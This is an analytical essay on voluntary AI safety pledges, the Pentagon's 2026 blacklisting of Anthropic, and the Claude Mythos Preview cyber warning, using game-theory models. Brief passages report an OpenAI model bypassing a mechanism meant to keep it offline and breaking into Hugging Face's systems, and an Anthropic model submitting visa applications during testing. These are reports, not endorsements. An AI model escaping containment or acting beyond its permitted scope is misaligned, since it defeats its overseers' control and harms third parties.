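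The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack new models before release to look for dangers, such as help with hacking or biological weapons. They agreed to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, let outsiders report flaws, and guard the weights of unreleased models, the numbers a thief would need to copy them. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on each important model's abilities and limits, study harms to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

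An outsider can easily see whether a company has published a report, but not whether it guards its model weights well. Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best models of mid-2023. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in May 2024, companies went further by promising to set thresholds in advance for intolerable risk. Each company said it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had made a similar promise on its own eight months earlier. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could keep its promise by setting them very high.

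The Paris Call is the vaguest of the four. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised to use outside testing where appropriate and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no common limits on risk.

### An accord of "believe" and "should"

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly pitched the 2026 accord to Donald Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The accord's title uses "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI, to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

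The single page recommends four layers of controls and audits, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, summarises:

1. Internal controls that track what a model can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check that it behaves as intended, and block it from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team inside the company to manage those controls.
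3. An external auditor to verify that the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the team, read the auditors' reports and see that the company fixes what they find.

Deutscher notes that the signers had already adopted several of these practices. Recommending them was therefore not much harder for a careless company than for a careful one.

The wording is also weak. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin applies a test from his former job at the US committee that reviews foreign investments. That committee can accept a company's promise to reduce a security risk only if the promise is effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signers wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Martin says a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should"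 because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The signers used "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

The companies may want those meetings anyway. Competitors can break antitrust law by agreeing to limit their products, and Amodei had asked the government to waive it for safety work. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly be read as a sign that the government would not object. If so, the firmest promise in the accord also benefits the companies that signed it.

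Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which is the agency best placed to act on a false safety promise because it can penalise companies for deceiving the public.

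The signers disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the matter as finished. Because the text suits people with such different plans, it is poor evidence of what any of them intends.

### Dates and auditors

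On 3 December 2026, after the six companies met with the president's AI task force, the White House published a schedule for the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee.

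The dates make the accord much easier to check. In September, nobody could have said when a company was late in hiring an auditor, but in January anyone will be able to ask for the auditor's name. The commitments are still voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined any model.

It could also hire an undemanding auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited assessments, so she would profit from stricter rules about who may do them. But good independent evidence supports her worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just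 below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by a second visit. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

Under the accord, the company hires its own auditor, as in the old Gujarat system. AI audits are probably easier to distort than pollution audits, because Gujarat had a legal limit on pollution, while each AI company will write its own minimum standards.

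### What the labs did after signing

The best evidence on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score the 16 signers on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53% and the highest was OpenAI's 83%, so companies that had signed the same commitments behaved very differently.

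The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The rubric gave credit only for what companies had made public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences, but it can say that an outside specialist has tested its security without saying how the security works. Wang and her colleagues recommend that companies which make public commitments also publish verifiable evidence of how they keep them.

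The score also rewards companies for documenting what they do, which is easier for large companies with policy departments, so OpenAI's 83% is better evidence of openness than of safety. The company ranked first in this table during the same period when, according to former staff, it was giving its superalignment team too few chips.

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it had a deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks. All twelve were among the 20 signers. The other eight, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published no framework that METR counted.

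One of the twelve, xAI, had met the deadline only technically. In February 2025 it published a draft that applied to future models it was not yet developing, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date, as TechCrunch reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025). It published a full framework in August, more than a month after releasing Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

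Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a first, short report on the model's safety about three weeks later. That August, 60 British members of parliament accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google replied that it was keeping them. Both positions are defensible. Three weeks is a long time for the public to use a powerful model without a safety report, but the delay is hard to call a breach because the signers had promised to be open about their safety work without saying how soon after a release they would report on it.

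Openness may have declined as competition grew. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, AI companies scored an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Scores fell partly because the researchers changed the questions, which made the test harder.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model which had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had first bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. On the day the six companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the break-in. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to test its models for dangerous hacking abilities, and it already had controls and staff who raised concerns, so the first two layers of the accord would have added little. An auditor who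 could read the warnings and take them to the board might have made a difference.

It is too early to judge compliance with the accord because its first deadline has not passed. But the government has shown some willingness to react when something goes wrong. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) reports that the task force took its first "action" after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested.

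### Reading signatures and refusals

A deadline can help observers tell sincere signers from insincere ones when both have signed the same commitment. Suppose ten of the 20 Seoul signers were sincere, and nine of them published a framework, as did three of the other ten, making up the twelve frameworks METR counted. Before the deadline, an observer would put the chance that any given signer was sincere at 50%. Afterwards, the chance would be 75% for a company that published and 12.5% for one that did not.

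The split between sincere and insincere signers is invented, and the real one could reveal less about who was sincere. A rich lab can easily write a framework, so perhaps nearly all the insincere signers with a reputation to protect wrote one. Some of the companies that didn't may have seen no point because they had stopped building models near the frontier. A deadline for something harder to fake, such as an inspector's report, would better separate the sincere signers from the insincere ones.

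Refusals can be more informative than signatures, but they can easily mislead, as the 2026 texts show. Microsoft attended the White House meeting but declined to sign the accord, then signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Google and Meta signed the accord but not the Paris Call. If every refusal were a sign of carelessness, all three companies would be careless, even though each signed one of two rather similar texts. Politics is a more likely explanation. The Paris Call came from the French president and the United States had not signed it, while the accord was apparently the work of a competitor's chief executive. Microsoft may also have been wary of promising audits it did not control, which would be evidence about its attitude to safety, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether that was its motive.

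A company's refusal to sign is easier to interpret when signing has legal consequences. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, which suggests that it objected to being bound. The refusal doesn't prove that Meta was less careful, because the code also covers copyright and a company might reject the whole code over one chapter, although xAI's decision shows that signing only part of it was possible.

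### A model in which promises work

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts, Francisco Santos and Luís Moniz Pereira, gives conditions under which such pledges could change behaviour. In the model, companies race in pairs for a large prize. A company can work safely, or it can skip precautions and move *s* times faster, with a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Companies copy whichever strategy is earning more, so profitable strategies spread.

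If the prize is much larger than anything the companies earn along the way, two careful companies do better than two reckless ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times as fast a company becomes by skipping precautions. But careful behaviour spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, companies end up racing although all of them would earn more by being careful.

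Suppose the prize is worth 100, careful development takes ten months, and the risk of disaster is 50%. The figures below are each company's average gain per month.

| | The other company is careful | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 5 | 0 |
| **Races** | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Each company gains more by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise to be careful is worthless by itself. The companies could instead sign a pledge that binds each only if both sign, with someone to slow any cheat they catch back down to the careful speed. A cheat who is caught shares the prize but still runs the risk of disaster, so it gains only 2.5. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 7.5 − 5*q*, and keeping the promise is better only when *q* is above one half. Refusing to sign is no better, because the other company is then free to race too and both get 3.75.

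Han and his co-authors compare this with a rule that punishes every company that skips precautions, whether or not it has promised anything. Such a rule does harm when the risk is low. At a 20% risk, two racing companies would get 6 each in the example above, more than two careful companies would get, so forcing them to slow down would waste some of the technology's benefits. Under the voluntary scheme, they don't sign and nobody punishes them. The paper finds that commitments backed by sanctions, from either the other companies or an institution, lead to socially good outcomes in every short race it considers.

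This supports voluntary pledges only if somebody can detect a breach and is willing to punish it. None of the four texts contains a penalty. Rivals could impose one, such as by refusing to share safety research with a lab that broke its pledge, but that would hardly slow a leading lab. A government could do more by withholding contracts or permits for data centres.

The model also assumes that a disaster hurts only the company that caused it. That may be true of a failed product, but not of an AI system that attacks other people's computers or helps someone make a biological weapon. When the damage falls on everyone, letting a company stay out of the agreement is no longer harmless, and the case for a rule that binds non-signers is much stronger.

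### Pledges that became law

The usual defence of soft commitments is that they let companies and officials work out good practice before anyone makes it compulsory. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord roughly this way, as a path towards a standard for industry self-regulation. The signers also left room for legislation, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

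Lawmakers have built on earlier pledges at least twice. Three months after the first companies signed the 2023 commitments, President Biden issued an executive order that made part of them mandatory. Companies training models above a certain size had to tell the government and hand over the results of their safety tests. The requirement lasted less than fifteen months, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

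California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, has been more durable. According to its preamble, major developers had already made this an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law is the best case for voluntary pledges, since labs that had already written frameworks made it hard for others to argue that it couldn't be done. But California might have passed a similar law without the pledges, which may only have shaped what it required.

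Pledges can also delay legislation. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. At the same White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI principles obsolete. A company that wants to avoid regulation has good reason to sign a voluntary accord, and so does one that hopes the accord will become law. If Congress took up a bill to make the outside audits compulsory, only the company avoiding regulation would lobby against it.

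## The US Defense Department's threat against Anthropic

Unlike the joint safety pledges, which carried no penalties, this case involved a severe one. In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, threatened to penalize Anthropic unless it dropped two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and within a week the government had carried out much of its threat. Court papers later revealed the two sides' private correspondence, so outsiders can compare it with their public statements.

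### Two limits and a deadline

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

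That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

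The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. No American company had ever received it, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other Claude as essential to it. He argued that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to piece together someone's whole life from data the government can buy without a warrant. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

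### What the government carried out

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced his own penalties a little over an hour later. The table compares the government's statements with what followed, using Lin's order and Lawfare's account of a July hearing.

| What the government said | What followed |
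|---|---|
| It might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without limits | It chose the supply-chain label instead |
| Anthropic was a supply-chain risk | Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March |
| No military contractor could do any business with Anthropic | The formal letter was narrower, and in July a government lawyer said the wider boycott was no longer in the case |
| Every agency must stop using Claude, and the government would never deal with Anthropic again | Many agencies stopped within days, but by April White House officials were discussing working with Anthropic on a new model |

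Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Lin blocked the penalties on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, and on 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation.

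The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

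### Did publicity make it hard to back down?

Hegseth delivered his ultimatum in a meeting, but Amodei described the threats in public two days later. After that, the government could not drop them without people noticing. Under Fearon's theory of audience costs, this could have made the threats more credible.

Suppose that carrying out the threat would do the department 6 units of harm, through disruption and the loss of a good model, and that living with Anthropic's limits would do it 2. The department would then back down if nobody was watching. If backing down in public did another 5 units of harm, the total would be 7, and the department would carry out the threat instead.

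Michael Tomz measured such a penalty in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). He asked American adults to judge a president's response when one foreign country invaded another. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to push back the invaders by force and then did nothing. 33% disapproved of the president who stayed out, and 49% disapproved of the one who made the empty threat. The United States did not fight in either version, so the 16-point difference is the penalty for breaking the threat. Politically active people reacted especially strongly.

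Researchers have found much less evidence of this penalty in real crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) looked at crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered. Leaders mostly avoided threats that would trap them, and the public cared more about whether the policy was good than whether it matched the leader's words. Marc Trachtenberg's *Audience Costs* (2012) examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

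The Anthropic dispute fits the critics' view better. Hegseth called his decision "final", but on 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here". There is no clear sign that voters punished the administration for this or for narrowing the boycott. Tomz told his respondents about the broken threat, but most voters would never have heard about either retreat, since the government made them through a formal letter, a private email and a lawyer's answer in court.

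Hegseth probably worried more about other AI suppliers than about voters. He had already ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so an exception for Anthropic would have encouraged other companies to ask for their own. Punishing one supplier can be worthwhile, even if it does the government a lot of harm, if it stops the rest from asking for exceptions. Lin concluded that the government wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic, although she thought its motive was anger at the company's criticism.

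### The cost to the department

Carrying out the threat also harmed the department. It gave itself about six months to remove a model that its secretary had just praised. Amodei said the department used the model for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. The department could limit its losses by turning to other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced a deal with the department at about the time of the break.

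If the department had wanted only a supplier that set no limits, it could have dropped Anthropic without penalizing it. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The additional penalties are evidence that it also wanted something else, which may have been to punish Anthropic, to deter other suppliers or, as it told the courts, to protect itself from sabotage.

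The fear of sabotage has some basis. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, but the military will need new models, and Anthropic could secretly train one to refuse certain tasks. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said at the May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". He later wrote the majority opinion, which found the department's fear reasonable. Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented.

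The department did not act as if it feared sabotage. On 2 March, Michael wrote a memo calling Anthropic "hostile" and an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later, he emailed Amodei that they were close to a deal. An official who feared sabotage would have been much less likely to send that email.

The sabotage argument also undermines the ultimatum. As the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat works only if the target believes that complying will prevent the punishment. Government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever its contract said. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties by accepting the department's terms. If Amodei had known this in February, he would have had little reason to give in. More likely, Hegseth would have accepted Anthropic's agreement,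 and the lawyers needed a different justification once the case reached court.

### What Anthropic risked and what it might gain

Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million agreement. The company told Lin that the full penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

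Anthropic had a reason to give the court high estimates of these losses, because it was asking for protection from them. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had since risen. Lin replied that her own order had held back the penalties. Their full cost is therefore still unknown.

In February, Amodei also had to guess whether the government would carry out its threat and whether a court would stop it. Suppose the full penalties would cost $3 billion, with a 50% chance that the government would impose them and a 30% chance that they would then survive in court. The expected loss would be $450 million, more than twice the maximum value of the agreement. With these invented figures, a company that cared only about money would refuse only if it expected to gain about as much elsewhere.

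Anthropic could have expected some gains from refusing. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and staff who had joined for that purpose might have left if it had done so. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the refusal probably impressed people it would like to hire. Some customers may prefer a supplier that resists government surveillance, but the court papers contain no estimate of this, and the customers who contacted Anthropic sounded frightened.

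Amodei also seems to have described the dispute differently to his staff. In his emails to the department, he expressed "tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise. In an internal memo that The Information published, he reportedly accused OpenAI and the department of "straight up lies" about their new agreement and praised Anthropic for holding its red lines "with integrity". He may have been franker with employees, but many of them wanted to hear this, so the memo is not clearly better evidence of his motives than the emails.

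His public refusal also made it harder for him to back down. After he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the department's terms, accepting them would have lost him more of his staff's trust than if he had said nothing. Publicity made a clash more likely because it made retreat harder for both sides.

### The refusal and Anthropic's other promises

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause training on 24 February, the same day Hegseth gave it the ultimatum. Two days later it risked billions of dollars to keep its limits on military use. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if Anthropic cares more about its place in the race than about revenue. It could refuse the Pentagon and still train new models, whereas a pause would have let its rivals get ahead.

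The refusal is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales to defend some of its principles, but much weaker evidence that it would slow down for safety while its rivals kept going. The refusal could even make a pause slightly less likely, because a company that loses government customers has a greater need for a better model to attract others.

The principles Anthropic defended were also narrow. The company had already agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use, and it objected to autonomous weapons mainly because the technology was not ready. It could drop that limit once it decided Claude was reliable enough, and outsiders would find that decision hard to check. Its objection to domestic surveillance is more lasting, because it rests on civil liberties as well as what Claude can do.

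Anthropic could not have verified that the military was respecting either limit, because the limits existed only in the contract and the company cannot see the military's prompts. Amodei said that, as far as he knew, the limits had never held back the military's use of Claude. Both sides were taking large risks over terms that apparently made little difference to daily work. This suggests that each cared a good deal about who would set the terms for later, more capable models.

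Anthropic had not changed its position when the appeals court ruled against it in September. If the full court also rules for the Pentagon, Anthropic will have to decide again whether to keep the limits. A second refusal would be better evidence of its commitment than the first, because in February Anthropic could still hope that Hegseth was bluffing.

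## Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put its sales at risk by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Less than six weeks later, on 7 April 2026, it made an announcement that could easily help its sales. It said that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It also said it would keep the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to fix their own software first.

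In the announcement, Anthropic claimed that the danger was real, that the company was ahead of its rivals and, mostly by implication, that it was careful. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a careless lab can discover a real danger, and being careful doesn't put a lab ahead of its rivals.

### What Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It wrote that the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

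To take advantage of a software flaw, an attacker needs a working method, called an exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), Anthropic's technical account, reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model built working exploits 181 times. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had built two in several hundred attempts.

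Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because developers had not yet patched over 99% of the flaws and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues partly solved this problem by publishing hashes, short codes computed from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic already had that exact text in April. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so the deadline for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement was 20 August. However, Anthropic chose which flaws to include.

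### The danger and the lead

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result is therefore good evidence that the model threatens small, poorly defended systems, but much weaker evidence that it threatens well-guarded ones.

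An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports on flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but found that only 1,094 deserved that rating, so the model often overstated how serious the real flaws were.

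Developers were slow to fix the flaws. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Five months after the launch, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes among 26,153 claimed findings. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

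The low number of fixes doesn't mean the flaws were imaginary. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic had withdrawn only 245 of the 2,736 findings on its disclosure ledger. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger, since nearly 90% of the claimed findings had not reached the ledger.

Whether Anthropic was ahead depends on which skill is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring how well models build exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics saw no gap between the two models because they used results for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others relied on tests where both models got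 nearly perfect scores.

Epoch AI found much less evidence of a lead in discovering flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was paying for a very large search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of those flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. This partly supports Schneier, who denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

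Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was a main reason for avoiding a general release. The Firefox test of that skill was better evidence that Anthropic was ahead than the "thousands of flaws", which made a better headline.

### Altman's bomb shelter

Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". In an interview that month, he compared it to telling you that a bomb is about to fall on you and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026).

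The $100 million was actually the value of the credits Anthropic was giving away. But free credits are a common way to win customers, and Anthropic planned to charge participants once the credits ran out. Altman also had an interest in dismissing a competitor's product. And if warnings from AI developers are just advertising, then his own warnings were too. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

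OpenAI's conduct was closer to Anthropic's than his remark suggests. On 14 April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on security work, and limited it to vetted defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises to expand the wider programme to thousands of individuals and argues against deciding centrally "who gets to defend themselves". On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced another limited preview, this time for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

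OpenAI released the ordinary GPT-5.5 widely, and no cyber catastrophe followed. That is weak evidence against Anthropic's warning, because GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits and had safeguards. OpenAI's decision to restrict its most permissive models is better evidence that the danger was real, since the company had good commercial reasons to show that Anthropic was exaggerating.

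Any lead Anthropic had was probably short. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which then scored 85.6% on the CyberGym test, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). Epoch AI considers the test almost too easy for the best models, so the 1.8-point difference is weak evidence of which model was better.

### Eighteen days from warning to release

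On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-class models safely. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first public model of that class (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model, Opus 4.8 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Alongside Fable 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

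This was consistent with the original announcement, in which Anthropic said it would keep Mythos Preview itself off the market but eventually wanted to release models like it. Blocking whole subjects is also a cruder and quicker safeguard than telling attackers from defenders, which makes the eighteen days less suspicious. The blocking made Fable 5 less useful to honest security workers, which a company that cared only about sales would have been less willing to accept. In October, Anthropic let more of these workers apply for access to its stronger cyber capabilities.

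The warning may also have hurt Anthropic by prompting government restrictions. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that in June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for about three weeks because of an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. When a lab tells customers that its model is powerful, regulators hear it too, which is the two-audience problem. But nobody has shown that the April warning caused the directive, and Axios could not establish why OpenAI was free to release its own cyber model.

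In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, Amodei used Mythos Preview to argue for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, including one of Anthropic's, if the tests found unacceptable risks. This is some evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic would give up the final decision over its own releases. It is not very strong evidence, because a rich lab can afford tests that might slow down a smaller competitor.

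### How a true warning can speed up a rival

An accurate warning can still make the race worse. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes the evidence, defenders can protect themselves. But advanced labs find such dangers more often, so a rival also learns that the lab may have made progress, and may speed up its own research to catch up.

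Speeding up is worth more to the rival if the lab that issued the warning is advanced, because the lab then has a valuable lead to contest. Suppose the benefit to the rival is 8 if the lab is advanced and 0 otherwise, and the downside is 5 either way, including the extra risk of rushing towards a confirmed danger. The rival breaks even when it thinks there is a 5/8 chance that the lab is advanced. Ding calls this belief threshold *u*, which is 0.625 here. The chance that the rival speeds up after a warning is *x*.

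Now suppose that 70% of labs with dangerous findings are advanced. Any lab gains 2 by warning, before subtracting the cost of preparing the warning. If the rival accelerates, an advanced lab loses 4 and a less advanced one loses 1.

The rival can't settle on always accelerating. Advanced labs would then lose 4 to gain 2, so they would keep quiet, and the rival would be chasing labs that had no lead. But it can't settle on never accelerating either. Both kinds of lab would then warn equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, and speeding up would pay. In equilibrium the rival accelerates just often enough to keep its belief at the threshold. With *q* for the share of labs with dangerous findings that are advanced, *G* for the gain from warning, and *A* and *L* for the losses of advanced and less advanced labs, the formula when *q* is above *u* is

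*x* = *G* / [*A* + (1 − *q*)*u*(*A* − *L*) / (*q* − *u*)]

or 1 if that is smaller. Here it gives 2/11.5, so the rival accelerates after about 17% of warnings. An advanced lab's expected loss from warning is then about 0.70, against 0.17 for a less advanced lab, and advanced labs warn only 71% as often.

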